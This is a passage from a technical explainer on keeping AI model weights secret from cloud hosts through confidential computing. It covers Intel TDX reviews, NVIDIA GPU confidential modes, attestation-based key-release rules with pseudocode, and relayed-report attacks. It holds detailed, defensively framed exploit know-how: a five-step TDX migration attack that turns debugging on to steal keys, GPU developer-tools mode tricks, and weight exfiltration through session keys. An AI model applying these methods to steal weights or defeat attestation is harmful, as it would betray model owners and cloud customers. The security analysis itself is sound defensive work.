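Google has reviewed TDX with Intel's cooperation and published two reports. The first, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), covers a nine-month review of version 1.0. The reviewers considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed 10 security issues, all of which Intel dealt with before releasing the processors. They had no TDX machine to test on and could not see the source code of MCHECK, the Intel component that verifies the server's configuration before TDX starts.

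The reviewers examined the parts of the module that behave differently when DEBUG is set. They found no way to use the debug-only functions on a production guest, although they called the DEBUG bit "an attractive target for memory corruption vulnerabilities". The module keeps each guest's attributes in a control structure in ordinary memory, encrypted with that guest's key. An attacker who corrupts the encrypted data cannot choose what it decrypts to, but needs only one bit to come out as 1. The neighbouring fields also seemed to tolerate random values, so a failed attempt might not crash the guest. The reviewers judged error-correcting memory sufficient protection against this corruption.

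The review also covered debugging of the processor itself. Intel or a cloud company may need to connect a hardware debugger to investigate a fault in a production machine, and such a tool could reach much more than one guest. If someone unlocks this access, the TDX module records it for the attestation report. The processor also clears its production keys, so the report's signature is invalid and a key-release service that verifies signatures will refuse the machine. The security of the unlocking procedure was outside the review's scope.

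Aktas and colleagues concluded that a guest's attributes never change, and that an owner who sees DEBUG at 0 in a report can therefore be confident it has been 0 since the machine started. Version 1.5 weakened that assurance by adding migration.

### How migration could turn debugging on

Migration moves a running guest to another server, for example so that the cloud company can repair the first one. A small confidential VM on each server, called a migration TD, checks that the move complies with the guest's migration policy and exchanges encryption keys with its counterpart. The TDX module on the old server then exports the guest's memory and settings in encrypted bundles, which the hosts transfer but cannot read.

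The new server needs the guest's attributes, so migration gives the module a second way to set them. TDH.MNG.INIT takes the attributes from the host when the host builds a new guest, and another function, TDH.IMPORT.STATE.IMMUTABLE, takes them from the encrypted bundle when the host imports one. The module requires an imported guest to be migratable, and it doesn't allow a migratable guest to be debuggable. A newly built guest can be debuggable if it isn't migratable.

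For Google's later review, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, examined version 1.5 and found that a host could mix the two procedures. Their attack, which exploits a flaw numbered CVE-2025-30513, turns a migratable guest into a debuggable one:

1. The host on the destination server starts importing the guest's settings while flooding the processor with interrupts.
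2. The module copies in the attributes, with DEBUG at 0, and checks them. It then pauses so that the host can handle an interrupt. The module still treats the guest as uninitialised.
3. The host calls TDH.MNG.INIT for the same guest, with DEBUG at 1 and a deliberately invalid value in another field. The module writes the new attributes before it reaches the invalid field. It then returns an error without restoring the old attributes.
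4. The host resumes the import, and the module finishes it without checking the attributes again.
5. Because the guest is now debuggable, the host can read the key that decrypts the migration bundles. The bundles contain the guest's private memory and processor state.

Swidowski and colleagues wrote a working exploit that changed the guest's attributes and printed the key. As a side effect, the attack prevents the host from importing the guest's virtual processors, so the altered guest cannot run normally. The host can get around this by building another guest from the decrypted bundles, or it can abandon the migration and use the stolen secrets against the original guest.

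The attack can run on a single server that acts as both source and destination. The host then starts a migration, never finishes it, and keeps exporting pages from the guest as it runs. A host owner could therefore watch the memory of a guest that appears not to have moved.

A model owner could lose the weight key this way even after correctly checking the debug bit. In the scenario Swidowski and colleagues describe, the guest has DEBUG set to 0, passes attestation and receives its secrets before migration begins. A key-release service that tests only bit 0 would release the weight key, and the host would then find it in the decrypted bundles. The service could prevent this by refusing migratable guests, which it does automatically if it accepts only the value 0x10000000.

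Intel fixed the flaw by adding a separate state for guests that the host has begun to import. The module rejects TDH.MNG.INIT in that state. Depending on the processor, the fix is in module versions from 1.5.24, 1.5.25 or 2.0.14 onwards. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers whose server doesn't yet have the fix to check in the attestation report that migration is off. Even on a fixed server, a careless migration policy could let a guest move to a vulnerable one, so the policy has to set a minimum module version for the destination. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its customers.

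The reviewers found four other, less severe vulnerabilities that exposed the TDX module's own memory. One let a malicious host read up to 8 KB beyond the intended data on the module's stack, which could help an attacker defeat other defences. The other three involved speculative execution, in which the processor runs instructions ahead of time and can leave traces of data that it should not have read. Unlike the migration flaw, none of the four gave the host direct access to a guest's memory.

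Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module, for migration and for running virtual machines inside a confidential VM. Every guest on the server has to trust the enlarged module, including guests that use neither feature. Refusing migratable guests blocks the attack on the debug setting but doesn't remove the extra code.

### A software module compared with a coprocessor

Both AMD and Intel rely on vendor-signed software to enforce the debug setting. On AMD, the secure processor's firmware enforces it and also signs the attestation reports. On Intel, the TDX module, which runs on the main processor, enforces the setting, and a separate SGX enclave signs the reports. A guest on either system must trust this software as well as the hardware.

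According to Aktas and colleagues, a TDX guest has to trust the processor, the TDX module and its loader, the signing enclave, and Intel's authenticated code modules, which are signed programs that run with special privileges. Their list excludes the server's BIOS and hypervisor. The authenticated code modules all share one privileged mode, so a flaw in one, even one unrelated to TDX, can undermine the others. The most serious issue in the 2023 review was in one of these modules. It would have let untrusted code run in the privileged mode and compromise every guest on the server.

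Intel's TDX module shares the main processor with software that may be hostile, which gives attackers more opportunity for speculative attacks like the three that Google found. A separate coprocessor avoids much of this exposure, but the theft of signing secrets from an earlier generation of AMD chips, described above, shows that an attacker can defeat that design too.

Intel has published the source code of the TDX module and its loader, so outsiders can look for mistakes in the debug checks. This is an advantage, although MCHECK remained closed in both reviews. The list of flaws Google found is not good evidence that TDX is less secure than SEV-SNP, because it partly reflects how closely the reviewers looked.

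On either system, a correct debug setting is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, so a key-release service also has to check that software's version. Intel gives each trusted component a security version number and raises it when fixing a vulnerability. The attestation report includes these numbers. After disclosing the 2026 flaws, Intel planned to update its attestation data so that customers could tell whether a server had the fixes. A service that ignores the version numbers could accept a migratable guest with DEBUG at 0 on a server where the host can still change DEBUG to 1.

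## Checking the GPU: confidential mode and developer-tools mode

The debug settings on AMD and Intel processors control access to the guest's main memory but don't affect the GPU, which has its own mode setting. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs can run with confidential mode off, with it on, or in developer-tools mode, which imitates confidential mode for profiling but lacks its protections. The host chooses the mode, and a separate attestation report from the GPU shows which one is in use.

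### How the weights reach the GPU

NVIDIA publishes few details of confidential mode, and much of the software is closed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues reconstructed the design in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) by adding monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver and running them with an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. They describe a protected region that can take up most of the GPU's memory, for example 90%. A firewall blocks direct access to this region from outside the GPU, even by the guest that is using it.

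The weights therefore reach the protected region indirectly:

1. When the NVIDIA driver loads in the guest, it performs a key exchange with a controller on the GPU called the GPU System Processor (GSP). Both sides end up with the same secret, which never crosses the connection between them.
2. Both sides derive session keys from the secret. On an H100 there are 44 of them, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory.
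3. The guest checks the GPU's attestation report and marks the GPU as ready for work.
4. The model server decrypts part of a weight file in the guest's private memory. It then asks CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, to copy the result to the GPU.
5. CUDA encrypts the data with a session key and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which the host can read.
6. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.

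Because CUDA's driver is closed-source, Gu and colleagues had to infer the last two steps. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and use them with OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Asad and Grunseid later found the same library in use with a B200, a newer Blackwell GPU. While they copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the guest, OpenSSL's decryption function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 GiB.

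The two ends also count their messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host records a message and sends it again, decryption fails because the receiver's count has increased.

Encryption limits the loading speed because only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured roughly 10 GB/s. At that rate, loading the 125 GB of weights for one GPU in the running example takes about 12.5 seconds.

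### Does the GPU encrypt its memory?

The H100 computes on plaintext and leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the GPU's confidential mode. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is inside the same package as the GPU chip. An attacker would have to open the package, which would probably destroy the chip.

The B200 probably works the same way, although Asad and Grunseid assume otherwise. According to NVIDIA's August release notes (2025), the encryption of external video memory mentioned earlier is a feature of another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. That card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where an attacker could more easily tap the wiring.

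The protection of weights in GPU memory therefore depends on the firewall. Gu and colleagues tested part of it by reading the 16 MB address range through which the host normally reaches a GPU's control registers. They made about 4.2 million reads on each of two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, about 0.02%, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA doesn't document what those 1,042 registers do, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why they have to stay visible. The test didn't cover what a host could do by writing to them.

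A host could also take the GPU from one guest and give it to another, so the firmware wipes the GPU's memory at every reset, before anyone can use the GPU again.

### What changed between Hopper and Blackwell

The trillion-parameter model needs eight GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, a direct connection between them. On Hopper, a confidential VM can use eight GPUs only in a variant called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not NVLink traffic, so someone who tapped NVLink could read the intermediate results. Blackwell can also encrypt NVLink traffic.

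Blackwell hardware supported confidential VMs with multiple GPUs before NVIDIA's software did. The August 2025 release notes allow only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, although Nertney and Mandakolathur described VMs with eight in a white paper from the same month. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with NVLink encryption on.

Blackwell also introduced the direct link encryption that eliminates the staging buffer. The processor and any PCIe switch between it and the GPU must support it too. The GPU can then read and write the guest's private memory directly. This is faster, but it makes checking the GPU more important, because a GPU that the guest wrongly trusts could reach the guest's memory as well as its own.

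### What each mode protects

The host changes the mode with a command over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. The new mode takes effect at the GPU's next reset.

| | Off | Confidential | Developer-tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Inactive | All active | Assume inactive |
| Performance counters | Available | Disabled | Available |
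| Encrypted transfers between guest and GPU | No | Yes | Yes, but don't rely on them for secrecy |
| Accepts work before attestation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attestation | Cannot confirm confidential mode | Passes if the firmware, driver and settings are as expected | Identifies the mode, so the check fails |

NVIDIA's descriptions of developer-tools mode don't quite match. The introduction to the H100 describes it as a partial mode "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur states that all encryption paths stay on and mentions unblocking only the counters. Both could be right if the GPU still encrypts its transfers, so that programs behave as they would in confidential mode, but no longer blocks the host from accessing its memory. NVIDIA doesn't specify which firewalls stay active. A model owner should assume that none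 do and that the host can read the weights.

The host cannot switch a GPU to developer-tools mode and read the weights already on it, because the switch requires a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory. However, the guest may load the weights again after the reset, so it has to check the GPU's attestation report before each load, even if the same GPU passed an hour earlier.

That report contains the GPU's identity and up to 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and configuration. The checking program compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

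### Why confidential mode disables the counters

Performance counters record how often events such as memory reads happen on the GPU. They don't contain the data itself, but Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu et al.) cites earlier research that reconstructed neural networks by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. Counters reveal much less than that traffic does, and are more likely to expose a model's structure, or how busy the service is, than the values of a trillion weights.

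Disabling the counters prevents the operator from doing most detailed profiling. According to the operations guide that NVIDIA (2025) issued late that year, the firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems, which shows where a GPU program spends its time. Asad and Grunseid started Nsight Systems on their B200s, but its GPU tracing shut off automatically.

CUDA events, the usual way to time work on a GPU, can also return negative durations in confidential mode. Some serving software runs several versions of a calculation at startup and keeps the fastest. If it times them with CUDA events, it may keep a slow one, and the operator will have trouble seeing why.

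An operator can still measure how long whole requests take, read a timer register on the GPU, and trace the system calls that programs in the guest make to the driver. For finer measurements, the operator can put a test machine in developer-tools mode and load random weights. Even there, the tools may be limited. NVIDIA's February 2024 release notes for the H100 (NVIDIA, 2024) list support for tracing and GPU crash dumps but not for cuda-gdb, a debugger that can stop a GPU program partway through. On Hopper machines in Protected PCIe mode, NVIDIA's profiling tools don't work.

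Operators can find some performance faults without the real model. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates one step of text generation, which involves about 181 requests to the GPU. Confidential mode made the step take 2.41 times as long, because each request took about 12 microseconds longer. They then combined the requests into a CUDA graph, which the processor submits as a single unit, and the step took only 1.04 times as long. An operator could run the same experiment on a machine that has never held the weights.

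### A GPU that is ready too early

Confidential mode has a safeguard for guests that don't check the GPU. The driver accepts no work until somebody sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, which the attestation software normally does after the GPU passes attestation. In developer-tools mode, this bit is already set when the GPU starts. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in February 2024 and advised users to attest the GPU before giving it any work.

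Suppose the host owner in the running example puts all eight GPUs in developer-tools mode before the model owner's guest starts. The guest has debugging off and its measurement is correct, so a key-release service that checks only the processor's report will send the weight key. The guest's startup script finds the ready bit already set and copies the weights to the GPUs, where the host may be able to read them. The model then runs normally, so the model owner sees no error. The attack needs no debug command or software flaw, and only a check of the GPUs' attestation reports would have caught it.

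NVIDIA still listed the issue in August 2025, in the release notes for its R580 driver, which cover both Hopper and Blackwell. It has since released newer drivers, including the one in *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), dated 3 August 2026. It is unclear whether they change this behaviour, so an operator should assume they don't. An operator can easily test this by starting a GPU in developer-tools mode on a machine without the real weights and checking whether it accepts work before attestation.

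Even if NVIDIA fixes this, the ready bit won't prove that anyone checked the GPU. A user can also set it by hand in full confidential mode, so a carelessly written startup script could set it without checking the attestation report. Clearing the bit later doesn't take a suspect GPU out of service gracefully, because the driver then fails to load and the operator has to reset the whole VM, according to the operations guide.

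### Which diagnostics remain, and who can read them

In confidential mode, most diagnostic information about the GPU ends up in the guest, because the driver runs there. NVIDIA advises against installing the driver on the host, since the host would then take control of the GPU and could not pass it to the guest.

| Diagnostic | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error codes | The reason a GPU operation failed | The program in the guest that requested the operation |
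| Driver log | Driver messages, including numbered fault codes that NVIDIA calls Xid errors | Guest administrators |
| Memory-fault records | Details of an invalid memory access on the GPU | The driver in the guest; the host can see only that a fault occurred |
| GPU crash dump | The state of the GPU when a program failed | Whoever can read the guest's files, or receives a copy |
| Health telemetry | The condition of the card | The guest through the driver, and the host through the BMC |

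A GPU crash dump needs the most care because it may include part of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's 2024 release notes list crash dumps as supported but don't specify whether that support covers full confidential mode or only developer-tools mode.

Gu and colleagues wrote a program that deliberately caused memory faults to see how the GPU protects the fault records. On an ordinary GPU, the driver can read these records from a shared hardware buffer. In confidential mode, the buffer is inside the protected region, so the GSP encrypts each record with a session key reserved for faults and copies it to memory shared by the guest and host. The driver then decrypts the record. The host can read a pointer that moves whenever a new record arrives, so it can learn when faults happen but not what caused them.

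On an ordinary server, technicians can get performance counters and much other information about a GPU through the BMC. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that confidential mode limits this to anonymous information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips through a direct electrical connection. But the BMC can still change the GPU's mode for the next reset, so someone given BMC access only to monitor temperatures may be able to turn the protections off.

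The traffic the host carries can reveal a little more. The driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their messages but leave the headers in plaintext. Gu and colleagues found that a host could locate the message queue by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address, and that a message's size can reveal what type of command it contains. They also timed 4,394 data transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones. None of this exposes the weights, but it may reveal the guest's activity to the host, even if the operator has turned off every log.

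### What a host gains by decrypting only the guest

GPUs in confidential mode can pass attestation even when somebody has launched the guest with debugging on, because the GPUs' reports don't cover the processor's debug setting.

The host can read the weight key from the guest's main memory and, if it has a copy of the encrypted files, decrypt the weights without reading them from the GPUs. Having the guest wipe the key as soon as the weights are loaded doesn't prevent this, because the host can pause the guest before then and read the key.

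Pausing the guest also lets the host copy the weights themselves. In normal operation, each piece may be in main memory for only a fraction of a second on its way to the GPU. A host that repeatedly pauses the guest can keep each piece there for as long as it takes to copy.

A more careful design might wipe the weight key and the weights from main memory after loading. The session keys have to stay there, because the driver and CUDA use them for every exchange with the GPU. A host that recorded the staging buffer during loading has all the encrypted weights and can decrypt them with the right session keys. This matters most if the host gains access to the guest only after loading, as it could with the Intel migration flaw described above, which works on a guest that is already running.

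Changing the session keys regularly would limit the damage, because the keys in memory would no longer decrypt the old recording. NVIDIA's software can do this in some configurations, but the August 2025 release notes list it as unsupported on Blackwell and in Protected PCIe mode. On those systems, a session key stolen three weeks after loading could still decrypt the recording. Encrypting the connection in hardware avoids the staging buffer, although the weights still start as plaintext in the guest's memory.

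A host with no recording would have to get the weights back out of the GPUs. Under the design that Gu and colleagues describe, it might be able to do this with only the session keys. When the driver needs data from the protected region, it sends the GSP an encrypted command with an address and a size, and the GSP returns the data encrypted with another session key. A host with both keys could try to forge the command and decrypt the reply, though Gu and colleagues did not attempt this. The host would have to match the message counts, and the GSP might refuse to read some addresses. The largest transfer Gu and colleagues recorded was 4,096 bytes, and at that size, copying 125 GB from each GPU would take about 30 million commands per GPU.

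A host that can also write to the guest's memory can alter the model server to copy the weights back out of the GPUs, as described earlier, without forging anything. Each GPU accepts the requests because they come from the guest that shares its session keys. CUDA decrypts the weights in the guest, and the altered code writes them to a page that the host can read. Asad and Grunseid measured 10.7 GB/s in this direction, so each GPU could return its 125 GB in about 12 seconds. The GPUs' firewalls would stay up, and a new attestation report would still show confidential mode on.

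## Releasing the weight key only to machines with debugging off

The key-release service has to check both the processor's debug setting and the GPUs' mode before it sends the weight key, because no single attestation report covers both. It applies a release rule, which is a list of conditions that every request must meet. If a field is missing or a check cannot run, the service should refuse the request.

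### The conditions

1. Genuine hardware. The signature on the processor's report must lead back to the maker's root certificate, and the maker must not have revoked any certificate along the way.
2. Approved measurement. The measurement must be on the model owner's list, and the owner has to take an image off the list when somebody finds a flaw in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack they call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", in which an intruder launches a retired image that can still get the key, breaks in through the known flaw and decrypts the weights.
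3. Debugging off. The service has to establish whether the report comes from SEV-SNP or TDX before it reads the debug bit, because the position differs.
4. Migration limited. The simplest choice is to refuse any guest that can move to another server. An owner who needs migration has to vet the software that handles the move and the servers it may choose.
5. Recent firmware. Each component that enforces the debug setting must be at or above a minimum version, which the owner raises after each relevant fix.
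6. GPUs in confidential mode. Every GPU needs a valid report that matches NVIDIA's reference values and does not show developer-tools mode.
7. A fresh report from this requester. The service sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the guest includes it in the report. A recording of an earlier report then fails. The report also has to identify the guest's public key and the connection on which the request arrived.

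The guest can identify the connection with an exporter, a value that both ends of an encrypted connection can compute from its secret keys. The guest hashes the exporter with the nonce and its public key, and the hash fits in the report's 64-byte field.

The hash can also cover the GPUs' reports, so that nobody can swap in reports from other GPUs on the way. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that rents GPU servers from anonymous owners. Similarly, each guest in that system puts the GPU attestation results in the equivalent field of its Intel report, so one signature covers both.

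### The rule in pseudocode

This version is for the running example, an SEV-SNP guest with eight GPUs:

```
release_key(request, connection):
    cpu  = request.cpu_report
    gpus = request.gpu_reports

    # Genuine hardware
    if cpu.type != "SEV-SNP":               refuse "wrong platform"
    if not valid_signature(cpu, AMD_ROOT):  refuse "bad signature"

    # Fresh, and from this requester
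    expected = SHA512(connection.nonce + connection.exporter
                      + request.public_key + SHA512(gpus))
    if cpu.report_data != expected:         refuse "stale or relayed"

    # Approved software
    if cpu.measurement not in APPROVED:     refuse "unknown image"

    # Debugging and migration off
    if (cpu.policy AND 0x80000) != 0:       refuse "debugging on"
    if (cpu.policy AND 0x40000) != 0:       refuse "migration allowed"

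    # Recent firmware
    for each part in cpu.firmware:
        if part.version < MINIMUM[part]:    refuse "old firmware"

    # GPUs in confidential mode
    if count_different(gpus) != 8:          refuse "wrong GPU count"
    for each gpu in gpus:
        if not valid_signature(gpu, NVIDIA_ROOT):  refuse "bad GPU signature"
        if gpu.nonce != connection.nonce:          refuse "stale GPU report"
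        if not matches_reference(gpu):             refuse "unknown GPU state"
        if gpu.mode != "confidential":             refuse "wrong GPU mode"

    return encrypt(WEIGHT_KEY, request.public_key)
```

On TDX, a single comparison of the attributes with 0x10000000 can replace the debugging and migration tests.

Suppose three machines ask for the key. The model owner has approved the image whose measurement begins 7c41 and requires version 24 or later of the secure processor's firmware. (These values are invented.)

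| | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce, exporter and public key | Match | Match | Match |
| Measurement | 7c41… | 7c41… | 7c41… |
| Policy | 0x30000 | 0xB0000 | 0x30000 |
| Secure-processor firmware | 24 | 24 | 22 |
| GPUs | 8, confidential | 8, confidential | 8, confidential |
| Result | Key released | Refused: debugging on | Refused: old firmware |

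Report A passes every test. Report B differs only in its value of 0xB0000. The service refuses to release the key for report B because 0xB0000 AND 0x80000 gives 0x80000, which is not zero.

Report C has debugging off, but the firmware that enforces the setting is out of date and may have a flaw that lets the host get around it. The host owner has to update the firmware before the guest can try again.

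The service should record the reason for each refusal and report it to the serving operator. The reason contains no secret, and without it an engineer may spend hours looking for a network fault when somebody has launched the guest with the wrong policy.

### Debug launches with a separate identity

The rule above works only if its author remembers to test the debug bit. A designer can avoid this risk by giving a debug launch a different identity, so that a rule that checks only the identity also refuses it.

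Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that a customer creates from part of a rented server, support this kind of restriction through attestation. An enclave's attestation document contains hashes called PCRs, including PCR0, which covers the enclave's image. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, enclaves launched in debug mode or with a console attached get PCRs that are all zeros. A key policy that requires the approved hash in PCR0 will therefore deny them the key, even if the policy's author never thought about debugging.

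The zeros block a debug enclave only if the key policy requires real hashes. A policy that has no PCR conditions, or that contains zeros a developer pasted in during testing, can still release the key. Prowler, a tool that audits cloud accounts, searches the past 90 days of logs for debug enclaves that called Amazon's key service and flags every key they used.

Prowler describes only PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 as zero in debug mode, whereas Amazon's page describes all the PCRs as zero. This could matter to customers who follow Amazon's advice to combine PCR3 and PCR8 for flexibility. PCR3 covers the parent server's access role and PCR8 covers the certificate that signed the image, so neither changes when the customer releases a new version. If Prowler's description is complete, a policy based on these two alone might accept a debug launch of a production image. Requiring PCR0 as well would prevent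 this, but the customer would then have to update the policy with every new image.

Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container, a packaged program, on a confidential VM whose operating system Google supplies. There is a production image and a debug image. The debug image allows remote login and writes to a serial log, so it provides guest access, and the processor's own debug setting can be off in both cases. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the fields that a policy can test:

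- The field `dbgstat` is `enable` for the debug image and `disabled-since-boot` for the production image.
- Production images have support attributes such as `STABLE`, which lasts about six months. Debug images have none.
- The GPU's mode is `ON`, `OFF` or `DEVTOOLS`.

Google recommends requiring `STABLE`. It advises against requiring `LATEST` for long-running work, because a new image may appear while the program is running and cause the next check to fail. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per VM, so it could not serve the trillion-parameter model.

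Google's separation depends more on whoever writes the policy than Amazon's does. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, a review Google commissioned, considered a customer who runs a container in Google's cloud but keeps the encrypted data with Amazon. If the customer's policy at Amazon omits the `STABLE` condition, the approved container can run on the debug image and still get access to the data. An attacker could then log in and copy the token that unlocks it. The reviewers found no major vulnerability in Confidential Space itself, but they wrote that "No existing control mitigates" this threat and recommended making the condition explicit in every such policy.

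With Amazon's design, any policy that checks the image hash also refuses debug launches, but with Google's, a policy can check the hash of the customer's container and still accept a debug launch. SEV-SNP and TDX are like Google's design in this respect, because the measurement stays the same when the host turns debugging on.

### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a complete system for hiding a model from the company that hosts it. The TEE contains a loader, a program that fetches, decrypts and runs the model. The same loader can serve many models. Its image is not secret, so the model's owner cannot hide a key in it. The loader's only connection to the outside is a tunnel through the host.

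The paper's reference design allows two layers of keys. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the key-release service, encrypts the first. The loader sends the encrypted weight key to the service with an attestation document containing a temporary public key. The service checks the document, decrypts the weight key, and re-encrypts it with that public key. Because the second key never leaves the service, an attacker who takes over the loader gets only the weight keys that the service has released to it.

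The service can run in the host's cloud or on the model owner's machines. The paper adds a third option, running it inside the TEE alongside the loader and generating the key there, so nobody outside the TEE ever holds it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this is effectively what a RAND report on securing model weights requires for models that must withstand state-sponsored thieves. It is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a service that keeps its key only in protected memory can never shut down without losing the key.

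For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key-release service offline except when a machine is loading the weights. In the running example, a machine uses the service for only a moment at each start, so the service could be offline for most of the month. But a machine that crashes at night cannot reload the model until a person or an automatic system reconnects the service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key. The running example uses one key for every copy, so a thief who stole it from one machine could decrypt files taken from any site. If each site had its own key, the thief would need files from the same site as the key.

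The paper warns that if weights can be decrypted inside a debug-mode enclave, they can probably be decrypted outside the TEE too. It gives no rule for particular processors, so an implementer still has to write the conditions above.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture is for proprietary models that run on a customer's own servers. The servers use Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across a group of machines, and each program runs in its own small confidential VM. Trustee, a set of open-source services, checks the attestation reports and releases the keys.

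In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the program's image, encrypts the model, and writes the release policy. After the confidential VM starts, software inside it obtains a nonce and collects evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest, the program and the runtime policy, which limits the requests the host can make to the guest. Trustee compares the evidence with reference values and sends the key if everything matches. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and unapproved GPU states.

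NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* also specifies a program with no remote login, no root shell and no way for Kubernetes administrators to run commands inside it. The runtime policy is part of the evidence, so a guest whose policy allows such commands should not get the key.

Who controls the reference values is less clear. In the key-release flow, the supplier of the confidential-computing software and the platform operator register them, but NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns ownership of them to the key-release authority. The design is supposed to hide the weights from the platform operator, among others, so the operator must not be able to approve its own images. The key-release authority should therefore check every value before it takes effect.

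The appendix also leaves open whether Trustee runs inside or outside the customer's cluster. A model owner who wants to keep the weights from the customer should run it outside, because the customer's staff administer everything in the cluster.

NVIDIA lists several threats that the architecture does not protect against:

- The application may log the data it handles. NVIDIA means prompts and responses, but a program that wrote the weight key to a log would cause the same problem.
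- Somebody may compromise an administrator of the attestation or key-release service, who can change what the service accepts.
- An attacker may infer secrets through side channels.
- An attacker may tamper with the hardware physically.

The list also includes a malicious image from the model provider and vulnerable code in the model server. NVIDIA repeats these exclusions in a version of the architecture for confidential VMs without Kubernetes.

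NVIDIA says the architecture gives the model provider exclusive control of the weights on the customer's premises. The guarantee excludes physical attacks, so this claim holds only against customers who are unwilling or unable to attack the hardware.

### How the rule goes wrong

A rule that checks only the signature and the measurement would accept report B. Leaving out the measurement is just as dangerous. Intel's minimal example policy for Trust Authority, its online attestation service, requires debugging to be off but has no condition on the guest's measurement. Intel notes that the service's default policies check only that the TEE is genuine and up to date. A weight owner who released the key on that basis could send it to a program that the host owner wrote to copy the weights.

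Intel's example also requires the TDX module's security version to equal 2. A minimum version would be more useful, because an exact match rejects newer firmware as well as older firmware, and an operator whose machines stop working after an update may be tempted to delete the condition.

A program can also test the correct bit but interpret its value backwards. If its author assumes that 1 forbids debugging, as it does on older AMD versions, the program will refuse report A and accept report B. The operator will notice the refusals at once and, under pressure to restore the service, may find that the machines work when launched with 0xB0000, which permits debugging, and leave them that way. Testing the rule beforehand on one good report and one bad one would reveal the mistake.

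Test settings can remain in production unnoticed because they don't cause anything to fail. Red Hat's *Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean-language guide to configuring Trustee, describes the default attestation policy as a test policy that users can override, and allows them to leave the list of trusted hardware hashes empty. These defaults make a first demonstration easier to set up. The safest precaution is to run a separate service for tests, with a key that decrypts only random weights. That service has no production key to release, even if somebody forgets to replace the test policy.

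Some services check a machine only when it starts. Patidar and colleagues repeat the check about every 72 minutes with a new nonce, and a machine that fails gets no more work. This can catch a GPU that has lost its confidential mode, or a machine whose firmware the owner no longer accepts. Repeating the check does not undo the release of the key, because a host with access to the guest's memory could copy the key long before the next check.

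Their system also ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation, which makes it harder for the server's owner to copy the VM to another machine. If the address changes for any reason, the VM's owner loses access to it and has to request a new one. The protection is limited because a server owner who controls the local network can put a second server behind the same address.

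Changing a key that may have leaked protects only copies of the files that nobody has stolen yet, because anyone who has the old key can still decrypt the stolen copies.

### Relayed reports

An attestation report can be genuine, fresh and correct in every field and still come from a different machine than the one at the other end of the connection. This problem affects attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. Some versions of attested TLS send the report during the opening handshake, when the two ends agree on keys.

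Suppose the model owner's service connects to a guest to deliver the weight key, and the guest's report contains the service's nonce but nothing about the connection. An attacker who controls the network can do the following:

1. The attacker answers the connection in the guest's place and receives the nonce.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine guest and passes on the nonce.
3. The guest returns a report that contains the nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the service.
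4. The report passes every check, so the service sends the weight key over the connection, and the attacker reads it.

Sardar (2026) outlined this attack in slides for a July meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The attack requires no debug access to the guest and no stolen key.

Other products put a hash of the guest's public TLS key in the report, so the attacker also needs the matching private key. CVE-2026-33697, published in March 2026, is a flaw of this type in CoCoS, a confidential computing system for AI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. An attacker would first have to extract the private key through physical access, a side channel or a speculative-execution attack. No patch was available at publication. The suggested precautions, such as updating firmware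 and checking every available field in the report, only reduce the risk.

The first attack is more worrying for model weights, because an attacker who can extract a TLS key from a guest's memory can probably extract the weight key the same way. Relaying a nonce, by contrast, requires only control of the network.

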